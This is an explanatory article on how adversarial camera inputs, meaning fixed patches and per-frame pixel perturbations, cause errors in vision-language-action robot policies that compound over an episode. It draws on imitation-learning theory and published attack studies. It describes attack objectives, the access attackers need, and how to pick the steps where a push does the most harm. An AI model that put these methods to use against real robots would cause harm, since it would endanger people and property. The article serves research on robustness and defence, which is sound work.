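# How adversarial camera inputs compound into errors in closed-loop robot control

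## How a camera-guided robot works in a loop

A camera-guided robot arm uses a policy, a learned function that maps camera images, and often a written instruction, to actions. After the arm carries out an action, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy uses it to compute the next action. Engineers call this closed-loop control because each action changes the scene in the next picture.

An adversarial input is an image that somebody has deliberately altered to make a learned model err. When an attacker alters a robot's camera images, the first effect is a wrong action. That action leaves the arm somewhere it would not otherwise have been, the next image shows it there, and the policy has to continue from that image even if the attacker has stopped. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason attacks on robot policies differ fundamentally from attacks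 on static perception, such as classifying photographs, where one prediction does not affect the next input.

### One step of control

For example, in one task from robomimic, a Franka Panda arm has to pick a soda can out of a large bin and place it in a smaller one. Robomimic is a set of manipulation tasks with human demonstrations that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) published with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. The simulator puts the can at a random spot and angle in the large bin at the start of each attempt, so no fixed sequence of motions will work. One camera views the scene from the front, and a second is mounted on the arm's wrist.

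A control step starts with the two pictures, plus readings of the hand's position and orientation and of the gripper fingers. From these the policy computes an action vector of seven numbers:

- three numbers for the displacement of the hand from where it is now,
- three for its rotation from its present orientation (the direction of this small vector gives the axis, its length the angle),
- one that opens or closes the gripper.

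The policy outputs 20 such vectors a second. A conventional low-level controller converts each one into a target pose and, to reach it, recomputes the joint torques 500 times a second, or 25 times per action. This controller has no camera, so it moves the hand to a wrong target as accurately as to a correct one.

The first six numbers are relative. If one action puts the hand a centimetre too far to the left, and every later action is the same as it would have been without the error, the hand stays a centimetre too far to the left for the rest of the attempt. The policy can correct the offset with a later action only if the offset shows in its observations. The policy usually outputs the numbers on a normalised scale from −1 to 1, which the robot's software converts to physical units. An error of 0.1 on that scale is a twentieth of the full range, and its size in centimetres depends on the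 conversion.

### Why image 40 depends on action 39

Write sₜ for the physical state at step t (the pose of the arm, the position of the can), oₜ for the images taken in that state and aₜ for the action. Three relations make up the loop:

- oₜ = R(sₜ): the cameras turn the state into images.
- aₜ = π(oₜ): the policy π turns the images into an action.
- sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ): physics turns the state and the action into the next state.

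Together, they give o₄₀ = R(T(s₃₉, π(o₃₉))). Image 40 shows the state after action 39, which the policy π computes from image 39. The state s₃₉ depends in the same way on s₃₈ and a₃₈, and so on back to the start, so image 40 depends on all forty actions from 0 to 39. At 20 steps a second, those actions cover two seconds of motion.

The robot's own movements change its camera images. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its whole image shifts with every movement, even when nothing else in the scene has changed. In the front view, the arm fills much of the frame.

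Some policies also carry memory from one step to the next. Mandlekar and colleagues also train a recurrent version, which updates a memory vector h at each step and resets it every ten steps: aₜ, hₜ₊₁ = π(sₜ, hₜ). An altered image at step 35 can then affect action 36 through both the position of the hand and the memory. A clean image at step 36 does not clear the memory, which is reset only at step 40.

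Whether later steps correct, preserve or enlarge an error depends a good deal on how the policy learned. Most policies for robot arms learn by behavioural cloning, in which people steer the arm by remote control and training adjusts the policy to match the person's action in each recorded state. In its simplest form, training minimises the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. The policy has no example of what to do when the hand is somewhere no demonstrator put it.

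### Policies that take an instruction

The robomimic policies each learn a single task and need no written instruction. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the can in the bin", and outputs robot actions. It is built on a vision-language model, a large network trained on pictures and text.

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual parts of these models. A visual encoder cuts the picture, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, into small tiles and converts each tile into a list of numbers, its embedding. Researchers also call these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. A language encoder converts the pieces of the instruction into embeddings too. The backbone, a large language model, takes both sets of embeddings and produces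 the action vector.

Three open models appear repeatedly in the attack literature. OpenVLA uses only the main camera and produces its action as discrete tokens, one at a time, much as a chatbot produces words. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of it, adds the wrist camera and outputs continuous numbers. π₀ also uses both cameras.

One call to the policy is a query. OpenVLA returns one action per query. OpenVLA-OFT returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted from one observation. In the set-up of Wu and colleagues, a chunk holds eight actions at 20 a second, or 0.4 seconds of motion. If the arm completes each chunk before the next query, the policy receives only images 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, and action 39 is the last action of the chunk predicted from image 32.

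An attacker who alters image 32 can spoil eight actions in a row, because the robot uses no new image to correct them until the chunk ends. Altering images 33 to 39 has no effect. Some systems query the model more often and blend overlapping chunks, which spreads an error differently.

### Episodes and how researchers score them

An episode is one attempt at a task. It runs from the starting state until the robot succeeds or reaches the step budget, the maximum number of control steps allowed. If the can is not in the small bin when the budget runs out, the episode counts as a failure, whether the can fell over, the hand kept circling the bin, or the arm was one step short.

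Policies get much more time than the human demonstrators needed. Mandlekar and colleagues set the time limit from the length of the demonstrations. Their single experienced operator needed 116 steps on average for the can task, just under six seconds, and a policy trained on those demonstrations gets 400 steps, or 20 seconds. For demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill, the average was 209 steps and the limit 500. A policy that misses its first grasp therefore has time for a second and perhaps a third, so a robot can go badly off course, recover and still succeed.

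The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task within the budget. Mandlekar and colleagues compute it from 50 episodes at a time, so each episode changes the rate by two percentage points. Xu and colleagues run 50 episodes on each of ten tasks and repeat the full set with three random seeds. They report the failure rate, which is one minus the success rate.

### The simulated test beds

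Nearly all experiments on attacked robot policies use simulators, which are cheap and safe. A simulator also lets a researcher run an episode twice from the same starting state, once with clean images and once with altered ones. If the policy and the physics are deterministic, any difference between the two runs comes from the alteration.

The standard test bed for VLA policies is LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another. It has 130 tabletop tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. A task succeeds when all of its conditions hold. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer has to be open and the bowl has to be inside, and the simulation stops as soon as both are true. The benchmark's own evaluation allows up to 600 steps per attempt.

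Two of its suites, with ten tasks each, matter most here. All tasks in LIBERO-Goal share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them, so the policy cannot identify its task from the first image. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instructions, which include "turn on the stove" and "put the wine bottle on the rack". LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks, such as putting both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket. If the robot fumbles the soup, it has fewer steps left for the sauce.

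Three robomimic tasks come up repeatedly. In the lift task, which is the easiest, the arm raises a small cube. The can task is the running example. In the square task, the arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod, which takes much more precision than the other two tasks, both in the grasp and in the insertion.

The other two test beds come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward instead of demonstrations. MetaWorld has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm, and its usual score, according to *Meta-World+* (2025), is the mean success rate across the tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of continuous control problems, most of which don't involve a robot arm. According to *dm_control* (2020), every episode lasts 1,000 steps, almost every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and no state ends the episode early. Damage from an attack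 is therefore measured as lost reward, which can reflect a stumble that a success rate would miss. A controller that stumbles and then regains its balance scores better than one that stays down.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attack agents of the Dreamer family on ten tasks from each of these two test beds. These agents learn a world model, an internal simulation of how their surroundings respond to their actions, and update a compact internal state with every new image. This state serves as the memory vector described earlier, so the effects of an altered image can persist inside the agent as well as in the scene.

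### Two ways to attack the camera

An adversarial patch is an image region that an attacker optimises to make a model err and then keeps the same across frames. The attacked image is (1 − p) ⊙ v + p ⊙ δ, where v is the clean image, δ is the patch, p is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch completely replaces the pixels it covers. Xu and colleagues use a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and Wu and colleagues adopt the same size. Such a patch is plainly visible, but an attacker could in principle print it as a sticker, without breaking into the robot's software.

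The attacker computes the patch beforehand. For their patch, EDPA (Embedding Disruption Patch Attack), Xu and colleagues use images from LIBERO to adjust the pixels in up to 50,000 rounds. They try to push the embeddings of the patched image as far as possible from those of the clean image and to disrupt their match with the words of the instruction. The objective doesn't include robot actions, so the attacker relies on the rest of the policy to turn the disrupted visual input into a wrong motion.

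Most experiments paste the patch into the image digitally, always in the same place. A real sticker would look different, especially in the wrist camera, where it would grow, tilt and slide out of the frame as the hand moved. Wu and colleagues say their study does not cover physical stickers.

A per-frame perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that the attacker computes separately for each attacked frame. The attacked image is oₜ + δₜ, where ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning no pixel may change by more than ε. If ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a person would hardly notice. Within this limit, the attacker looks for the change that does the most harm by some chosen measure, such as the change in the policy's output. The quick method computes the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the harm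 and shifts it by the full ε at once. The slower and usually stronger method takes many small steps and brings the result back within the limit after each one.

Per-frame perturbations are harder to carry out than a fixed patch. The attacker must intercept each frame between the camera and the policy, then finish computing the perturbation before the policy uses the frame. At 20 frames a second, that allows 50 milliseconds per frame. Experiments in a simulator can ignore this limit because the simulated robot waits for the computation to finish. Unlike a fixed patch, each perturbation is fitted to the current scene, including the effects of earlier perturbations.

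Both methods normally start with white-box access, which Zhang and colleagues define as full access to the model's parameters, its gradients (which show how the output responds to each small change in the input) and its internal states. Xu and colleagues compare their own attack, EDPA, with two earlier patch attacks on OpenVLA. The earlier attacks need the parameters of the entire model, while EDPA needs only those of the encoders. An attacker facing a robot with secret weights would still not meet this weaker requirement.

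Whatever the method, the attacker also has to choose the exposure, meaning which frames of the episode carry the adversarial input.

Suppose that in the can task an adversarial patch lies beside the bins, in view of the front camera, and that the policy returns one action per query. At step 39 the hand is just above the can. On a clean image the policy would output a displacement straight down, but on the patched image it outputs one that goes down and a centimetre to the left. The difference between those two outputs, for the same state of the arm and the can, is the action deviation. Image 40 then shows the hand low and off to one side. If the patch is still there, the policy is working from a corrupted image of a scene in which the hand is already out of place. If the patch has been removed, image 40 accurately shows the hand in the wrong place, perhaps with one finger resting on the rim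 of the can, and there are 360 steps left in the budget.

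## How one wrong action grows or dies out

Even without an attacker, every learned robot policy makes small errors that can put the hand in the wrong place. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains policies on demonstrations, have studied the consequences of such errors since at least 2010. Their theory is a good place to start because an attacker exploits the same control loop.

### Covariate shift

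Suppose that in the can task, on clean images, the policy lowers the hand to a position that was rare in the demonstrations. The policy then has to extrapolate its next action from other positions. If that action is also wrong, the hand moves to a position that was even rarer in the demonstrations.

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it receives in use. An image classifier can suffer from it, for example when somebody replaces the camera, but a robot policy causes the shift by its own actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) objected that standard practice treated imitation as ordinary supervised learning even though the learned policy influences the inputs on which it will be tested.

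The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead to observations missing from the training data, and concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop. According to *DRAP* (2026), which concerns robots that learn tasks one after another, deviations can add up to a failed task even while the prediction error at each step stays small.

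### The εT² bound

The classic theoretical result limits how much damage these errors can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. An episode has T steps, and each step carries a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 0 when the robot is on course and 1 when it is not. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π* is the expert. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. (This ε is a probability, unrelated to the pixel limit of a per-frame perturbation.) Then

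J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until the policy makes its first mistake, it is in a state that the expert could have reached, so the error ε measured on the expert's states still applies. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, nothing guarantees what the policy will do, so the bound uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every step, or at most T in total. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives a bound of T²ε.

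With ε = 0.001 and an episode of 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 10%, and the expected extra cost is at most 10 steps. An episode of 400 steps, the maximum in the can task, raises these bounds to 40% and 160 steps. The cost bound grows sixteenfold when the episode is four times as long because a longer episode has more chances for a first mistake and more time left after it. A classifier with the same error rate would average 0.4 mistakes on 400 unrelated photographs.

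The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do behave this badly. Suppose each correct output is the XOR of the previous output and a new input bit, so it flips when the bit is 1 and stays the same when it is 0. After one wrong output, a model that applies the rule correctly will be wrong at every later step. The lecture notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) point out that the learner could recover only by making another mistake, and the expert's demonstrations contain no mistakes to learn from.

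Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence problem of this type: T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With an error rate of 1% per step (ε = 0.01) and 100 steps (T = 100), it gives about 29 mistakes. If the model received the correct previous output at every step, it would make one mistake on average.

Robot arms seldom work like the XOR rule, because a hand that drifts a little in open space can usually be steered back. The T² bound doesn't account for this recovery.

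### Correction by the expert

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, gives the policy examples of recovery. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The learned policy controls the robot, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the second step starts again.

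In early rounds, the expert can control the robot for a random share of the steps, because a poor first policy would otherwise collect a lot of data from states that a better policy never visits.

The guarantee for this method depends on u, the largest increase in the remaining cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. If ε now stands for the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself reaches, then J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε. The proof compares episodes in which the policy takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Giving the policy one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability that its action differs from the expert's at that step. Summing over all T steps gives a total increase of at most uTε.

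If the expert needs only a few steps to undo any mistake, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with the length of the episode. For ε = 0.001, T = 400 and u = 5, the bound on the extra cost is 2 steps instead of 160. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, for example by knocking the can off the table, u can be as large as T. The bound is then T²ε again, so the expert's corrections have not improved it. The same policy can have a small u while the hand crosses open space and a very large u near the edge of the table.

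Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-driving game and Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier methods on both. With a robot arm, a person has to spend time supplying the corrections. Researchers still use variants of DAgger on current robot policies, as in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Both bounds count an action as a mistake unless it matches the expert's exactly. This works for a game with a few buttons, but a robot policy outputs continuous values, so 0.3127 counts as a mistake if the expert's value is 0.3125. The policy is then wrong at practically every step, ε is about 1, and a limit of T² on the extra cost is useless because the cost cannot exceed T anyway. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a version of this point in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.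 A learner given n exact samples of a smooth enough function can reduce its average distance from the function to about 1/n, yet it is still expected to differ from the function everywhere outside those samples.

For continuous actions, then, the size of an error matters, along with what the loop does to it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loop can multiply errors exponentially even in systems that look harmless. They call a system stable if the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, apart from a fixed multiplier. Their main theorem assumes all of the following:

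- The system is stable when left alone, and also when the expert controls it.
- The expert and the physics are smooth and deterministic.
- The learner has only recordings of the expert. It does not know the physics and cannot try anything out.
- The learned policy is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

Under these conditions, there are problems where the learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some εₙ, which shrinks with the number n of demonstrations, but its error in execution is at least a constant times the smaller of 1.05^H εₙ and a cap. Here H is the number of steps (T above), and the cap depends on how steep and how curved the learned policy may be. Since 1.05^H is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200, in the worst case the lower bound reaches the cap well within an ordinary episode. The lower bound holds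 for every method that learns from the demonstrations, including methods that also know the task's reward.

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart, because in the demonstrations the state varies only along a line on which the two systems and their experts behave identically. Each system is stable on its own, and its expert keeps it stable, but either expert would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. A smooth policy that copies the expert along the line must also respond somehow to a deviation from it, and whatever that response is, the deviation grows in at least one of the systems.

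If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor becomes 2^H for every policy, however complicated. This second theorem requires H to be at most half of e^(d/8), where d is the number of dimensions in the state, so a horizon of 100 steps requires at least 43 dimensions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the stable construction. As training continued, the policies' error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in execution. Purely random actions did better over time than any learned policy. Random pushes die out in a stable system, whereas a learned policy that responds slightly wrongly reinforces its own errors. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action in several steps, did better than plain behavioural cloning, and those that output action chunks did better still.

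These theorems prove that bad problems exist, but not that picking up a can is one of them, and dropping any one of several assumptions breaks the argument for the stable case. A policy with memory can infer from its first few steps which of the two systems it is in. A policy whose randomness depends on the state, or one with abrupt jumps, can stumble on the right response and stop there. If the learner knows the physics, it can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Plain behavioural cloning also provably avoids exponential error growth, even in a system that is unstable when left alone, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

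Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add random noise to some of the executed actions while the expert performs the task, so that the recordings show how the expert gets back on course. In their analysis, a single round of such data is enough, without DAgger's repeated queries to the expert. They also argue that arms controlled by hand position are usually stable, because the low-level controller pulls the hand back towards its target after a small disturbance. This argument applies to commands that specify an absolute position, but the can task uses relative commands, which leave an offset in place.

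### How fast errors grow in simulated tasks

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this growth directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, including lift, can and square from robomimic. From a given state, he ran the simulation with and without a small random error added to the movement part of one action. The size of the error matched the policy's typical error on held-out demonstrations. He fitted a constant growth rate to the distance between the two runs, once with the arm replaying the rest of the recorded actions unchanged and once with the policy computing a new action at every step.

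In the replayed runs, the distance grew by a median of about 1% per step over 24 steps for the can task and 2.6% for hanging a tool on a frame, the task that needs the most precision. The medians for all twelve tasks lay between 0.6% and 2.6%. Most of the growth came early. Over the policies' own chunks of eight actions, the medians were about 5% to 12% per step, and over a longer window the distance levelled off.

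The share of states that count as clearly unstable depends a good deal on the window. Goyal counted a state as clearly unstable if the fitted rate amounted to at least a doubling over the window and was distinguishable from noise, and as clearly stable if it amounted to a halving. Over 24 steps, 15% of the demonstrated states in the can task were clearly unstable, 3% were clearly stable, and 82% were neither. Over the first 8 steps, 61% were clearly unstable.

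Recomputing the action from a new observation at every step often stopped the error from clearly growing, but rarely made it shrink. Only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable, compared with hundreds of others. Goyal attributes this to training only on expert demonstrations, which gives the policy little practice in recovering. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and each test involved one small random error and at most 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds at 20 steps per second. It still provides realistic numbers for a simple model of an attack.

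### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from an experiment. Let e(t) be the distance in millimetres between the hand's actual position and the position it would have had without an attack. Each step multiplies the existing distance by a factor λ and adds a new error b:

e(t+1) = λe(t) + b.

*SegDiff* (2026) derives a similar recursion for behavioural cloning as a worst-case bound, which grows at least quadratically with the number of steps and exponentially if the factor is above 1.

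Suppose the attack adds b = 1 mm in the same direction at each of 20 steps, then stops, so b = 0 for the next 20 steps. The 40 steps take two seconds.

| λ | What the loop does with an error | After 20 attacked steps | After 20 more clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | shrinks it by 10% per step | 8.8 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 1 | preserves it | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.03 | enlarges it by 3% per step | 27 mm | 49 mm |
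| 1.1 | enlarges it by 10% per step | 57 mm | about 385 mm |

With λ = 0.9, the error cannot exceed 10 mm however long the attack lasts, because at 10 mm the loop removes as much error per step as the attack adds. Once the attack stops, the error halves about every seven steps. With λ = 1, all the error the attack added remains. The row for λ = 1.03 is near the upper end of Goyal's medians over 24 steps, but it extends the growth to 40 steps, beyond the range he measured. With λ = 1.1, most of the error builds up after the attack ends.

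The factor λ also determines which attacked steps matter most. For λ = 1.1, the millimetre added at the first step grows to 41 mm by the end, while the one added at the twentieth step grows to only 6.7 mm. For λ = 0.9, later steps matter more, because almost nothing remains of the millimetre added at the first step and about an eighth remains of the one added at the twentieth.

The direction of the errors also makes a large difference. If λ = 1 and each 1 mm error points left or right at random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical distance after 20 steps is √20, or about 4.5 mm, instead of 20 mm. A policy's ordinary errors may partly cancel like this. Errors from an attack that consistently pushes in one direction don't cancel, so they can add up to a greater distance even if each one is no bigger than an ordinary error.

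### Where the example fails

A real arm does not have one fixed λ. An 8 mm offset may be harmless in open space, but just above the can it may make the fingers push the can over instead of closing around it. To find such moments, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, estimate for each state in a demonstration how much a small change in the action could raise the chance of failure. When the robot has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, the estimate peaks while the gripper lines up with the handle, just before contact. A small error there can make the hammer fall, but the robot can usually recover from errors of similar size far from this phase.

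The equation also fails on contact. If the hand hits the rim of the bin, the distance e(t) stops growing while the force on the hand increases. The table and the arm's reach limit the distance too, so an arm at λ = 1.1 might well never reach 385 mm. The levelling-off Goyal reports is consistent with this, and he suggests that the geometry of the task limits how far apart the two runs get after they first separate.

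A missed grasp changes the state of the can as well as the hand. If the can is lying on its side, returning the hand to within 1.1 mm of its planned path doesn't help, because that path was planned for an upright can. The equation includes only the hand's distance from its path, so its result would look like a nearly complete recovery.

The error that the policy adds also varies. Because of covariate shift, it is likely to grow as the hand moves further from the demonstrated positions. A larger error can then push the hand further away, so a loop that shrinks offsets of 5 mm may enlarge offsets of 50 mm. The example leaves this out by setting b to zero once the images are clean.

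The phases of a task can also bring an error down. *ContextFlow* (2026) reports the average distance between a policy's path and an expert's over 50 test episodes of a two-stage pick-and-place task. Two versions of the policy had similar errors for the first 30 steps. The error of the version that generates its output piece by piece then grew noticeably. Around step 60, near the end of the first stage, the measured error fell slightly. No attacker was involved, so the results show only how ordinary errors behave.

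Researchers score each episode as a success or a failure, and whether an error changes that score depends partly on the step budget. A 20 mm error that persists for a second may not affect the outcome of the can task, where the budget leaves plenty of time for a correction. In a task with less time, an error that shrinks to 1.1 mm can still cause a failure if the detour has used up the remaining steps.

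### When an attacker chooses the error

The bounds above use the learner's own average error, ε. If ε is 0.001, the policy rarely makes a mistake in a familiar state, and the T²ε bound weights the consequences by that low rate. An attacker can make the first mistake nearly certain and choose the step at which it happens. A policy with a tiny ε on clean images may output a badly wrong action on every patched image, so ε is a poor guide to its performance under attack.

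The handover argument behind uTε still holds if the clean policy replaces the expert. Let w be the largest increase in expected remaining cost that one wrong action can cause when the policy continues on clean images. It can be much larger than u because the learned policy, rather than the expert, has to recover. An attack on k steps adds at most kw to the expected cost, and never more than the length of the episode. The effect of a wrong action depends on the state in which it occurs, so neither ε nor the number of attacked frames alone determines the outcome. If w is small, an attacker needs many steps to cause a large increase in cost. If a wrong action in a single state, such as the last moment before the grasp, can add nearly the length of the episode to the expected cost, attacking that one step can be enough.

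Ciftci and colleagues estimate something close to w. They freeze a policy and train a second network, an adversary, which may add a disturbance of limited size to each action and earns its reward from failed episodes. Alongside it they train a function Q(s, a), which is higher the more likely failure is after action a in state s. The score of a state is

max over δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where a is the expert's action and δ any permitted disturbance. A score near zero means that no disturbance within the limit matters much. They note that the adversary has an easier search than a network that learns to correct a policy, because there are more actions that break a task than actions that rescue it.

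Their adversary changes the action directly. An attacker who alters the camera input can produce only the actions that the policy outputs for some permitted image, and the range of those actions depends on the policy and the attack. A fixed patch gives the attacker even less control, because the same pixels are used in every frame. EDPA, the patch of Xu and colleagues, does not target a particular action, so its errors might point in different directions and partly cancel.

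The remedies for covariate shift don't fully cover adversarial inputs. DAgger collects corrections for states that the learned policy reaches by itself, but an attacker can push the arm into other states. Adding noise during demonstrations widens the recorded path by roughly the distance the noise can move the hand before the expert corrects it, and a steady push in one direction can move the hand farther. Neither remedy, as described, adds patched images to the training data, so while the patch is in view, the image is unfamiliar to the policy even if the hand is exactly where a demonstrator would have had it.

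## Judging an attack on one prediction or on a whole episode

Researchers score an attack on an image classifier by altering photographs that the model labels correctly and counting how many labels change. If 300 of 1,000 labels change, the attack has a success rate of 30%. The label of one photograph does not affect the next photograph, so their order does not matter. An attacker who does the most harm to each photograph separately also does the most harm to the set.

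None of this holds for an episode of robot control. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran 500 episodes on each LIBERO suite. At 300 steps per episode and one query per step, that would be 150,000 predictions but only 500 outcomes. The order of the predictions matters too, because earlier actions, including the attacked ones, determine the later images. The same wrong action can be harmless at one step and make the task fail at another, as Ciftci and colleagues found with the hammer.

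OpenVLA illustrates the difference clearly because it chooses actions much as a classifier chooses labels. It divides the range of each of the seven action numbers into 256 bins and picks one bin for each number. On a scale from −1 to 1, a bin is less than 0.008 wide. An attack that moved every choice to the neighbouring bin would have a 100% success rate if success meant changing the predicted bin, but the arm would hardly deviate. Even 100 such errors in the same direction, with no correction, would add up to about 0.78, which is less than the largest displacement the policy can command in a single step.

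Small errors can still make an episode fail if they all leave out the same necessary movement. One of the patches that Wang and colleagues tested pushes the hand's displacement along one axis towards zero. If the patch works, the error at each step is the short distance the hand should have moved along that axis. These missing distances add up, and the hand doesn't reach the object. On average, 99.5% of episodes failed with this patch, compared with 23.5% on clean images.

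### Action errors and failed tasks

A fairly large action error can also do little harm. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the action errors and failures that two attacks caused in π₀.₅, a later model in the π₀ series. In this set-up, the policy starts each action chunk as random numbers and refines them in five steps. One attack optimizes pixel changes to move the finished actions as far as possible from the clean ones. The other, the Tau-Path Coupled Attack, also pushes the intermediate steps off course. "Trajectory" in the title refers to these refinement steps, not the path of the arm. Both attacks compute a new perturbation at every query, with the same amount of computation, and neither optimizes beyond the actions that the robot is about to carry out.

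The table gives the results on three tasks from LIBERO's spatial suite. The action shift is the average size of the action deviation. The loss is the success rate on clean images minus the success rate on attacked images, in percentage points.

| Task | Pixel limit (of 255) | Shift, finished actions only | Shift, path-coupled | Loss, finished actions only | Loss, path-coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
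| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 87 | 91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 17 | 38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 22 | 35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 43 | 47 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0 | 5 |

At the largest limit, the path-coupled attack shifts the actions 36% further than the other attack, but both make nearly every episode fail, so the failure rate does not distinguish them. At tighter limits, the attack with the larger shift also causes more failures in the same task. Across tasks, a larger shift does not always do more harm. A shift of about 0.9 lowers the success rate by 87 points in task 1 and 47 in task 3, and a shift of 0.35 in task 3 does less harm than a shift of 0.21 in task 1. Equal action errors can also lead to different outcomes within one task, as the matched controls in the section on recovery show.

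Pan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to one policy, digital perturbations and simulation. They did not measure contact forces or collisions, and they warn against reading the action shift as a measure of physical harm. The samples are small, with eight or nine random seeds per condition after they excluded seeds on which the policy did poorly without an attack. They report three episodes per seed, but the losses they plot for single seeds are multiples of 0.2, which three episodes cannot produce. The number of episodes behind each figure is therefore unclear.

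### The worst action and the worst episode

If the size of an action error does not determine its consequences, an attacker who causes the largest possible error at every step may not do the most harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

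An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step control. In state s, an agent takes action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Zhang and colleagues add an adversary that replaces the state the agent observes with another, ŝ, from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment continues from the true state s. This fits a per-frame perturbation well, because changing the pixels does not change the physical scene.

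For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the total reward that the agent can still expect from state s under the strongest attack. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At each step the adversary chooses only what the agent observes now, but V(s′) makes that choice depend on the rest of the episode. An attack that only maximises the action deviation leaves out this term.

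Suppose the hand is just above the can and the attacker can choose between two alterations. One makes the hand jump five centimetres upwards, after which the policy recovers and succeeds 95% of the time. The other moves the hand one centimetre sideways, so that a finger tips the can over and the success rate falls to 30%. An attacker who maximises the action deviation chooses the first alteration, whereas one who uses the equation chooses the second.

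The strongest attack may need to let the agent take some correct actions. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a small grid. One final square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both go right from there. An attack that pushes the agent off its best action at every step makes it less likely to go right at this square, which keeps it away from the worst ending. In a second grid, the attacker uses the same method but may skip some steps. The attack still misses the worst ending because it takes no account of where that ending lies.

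Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call such attacks "myopic" in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. They also prove that there is always a strongest attack that pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as the limit allows in some direction. The attacker has to plan ahead to find the right direction in each state. One part of their method therefore learns from whole episodes which direction to push in, and the other computes the altered image. Learning whole altered images directly would be far harder, because an image has thousands of pixels, whereas an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

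In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), several of whom had proposed the framework, measured how much damage a per-step attack misses. They trained a neural network as the adversary, rewarding it for lowering the agent's reward. They tested it on four simulated walking and running bodies and compared it with earlier attacks under the same limit on each observation. These included the maximal action difference attack, which changes the action as much as possible at every step, and Robust Sarsa, which uses a learned estimate of the future reward that follows each action. The table gives the agent's average reward over 50 episodes, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

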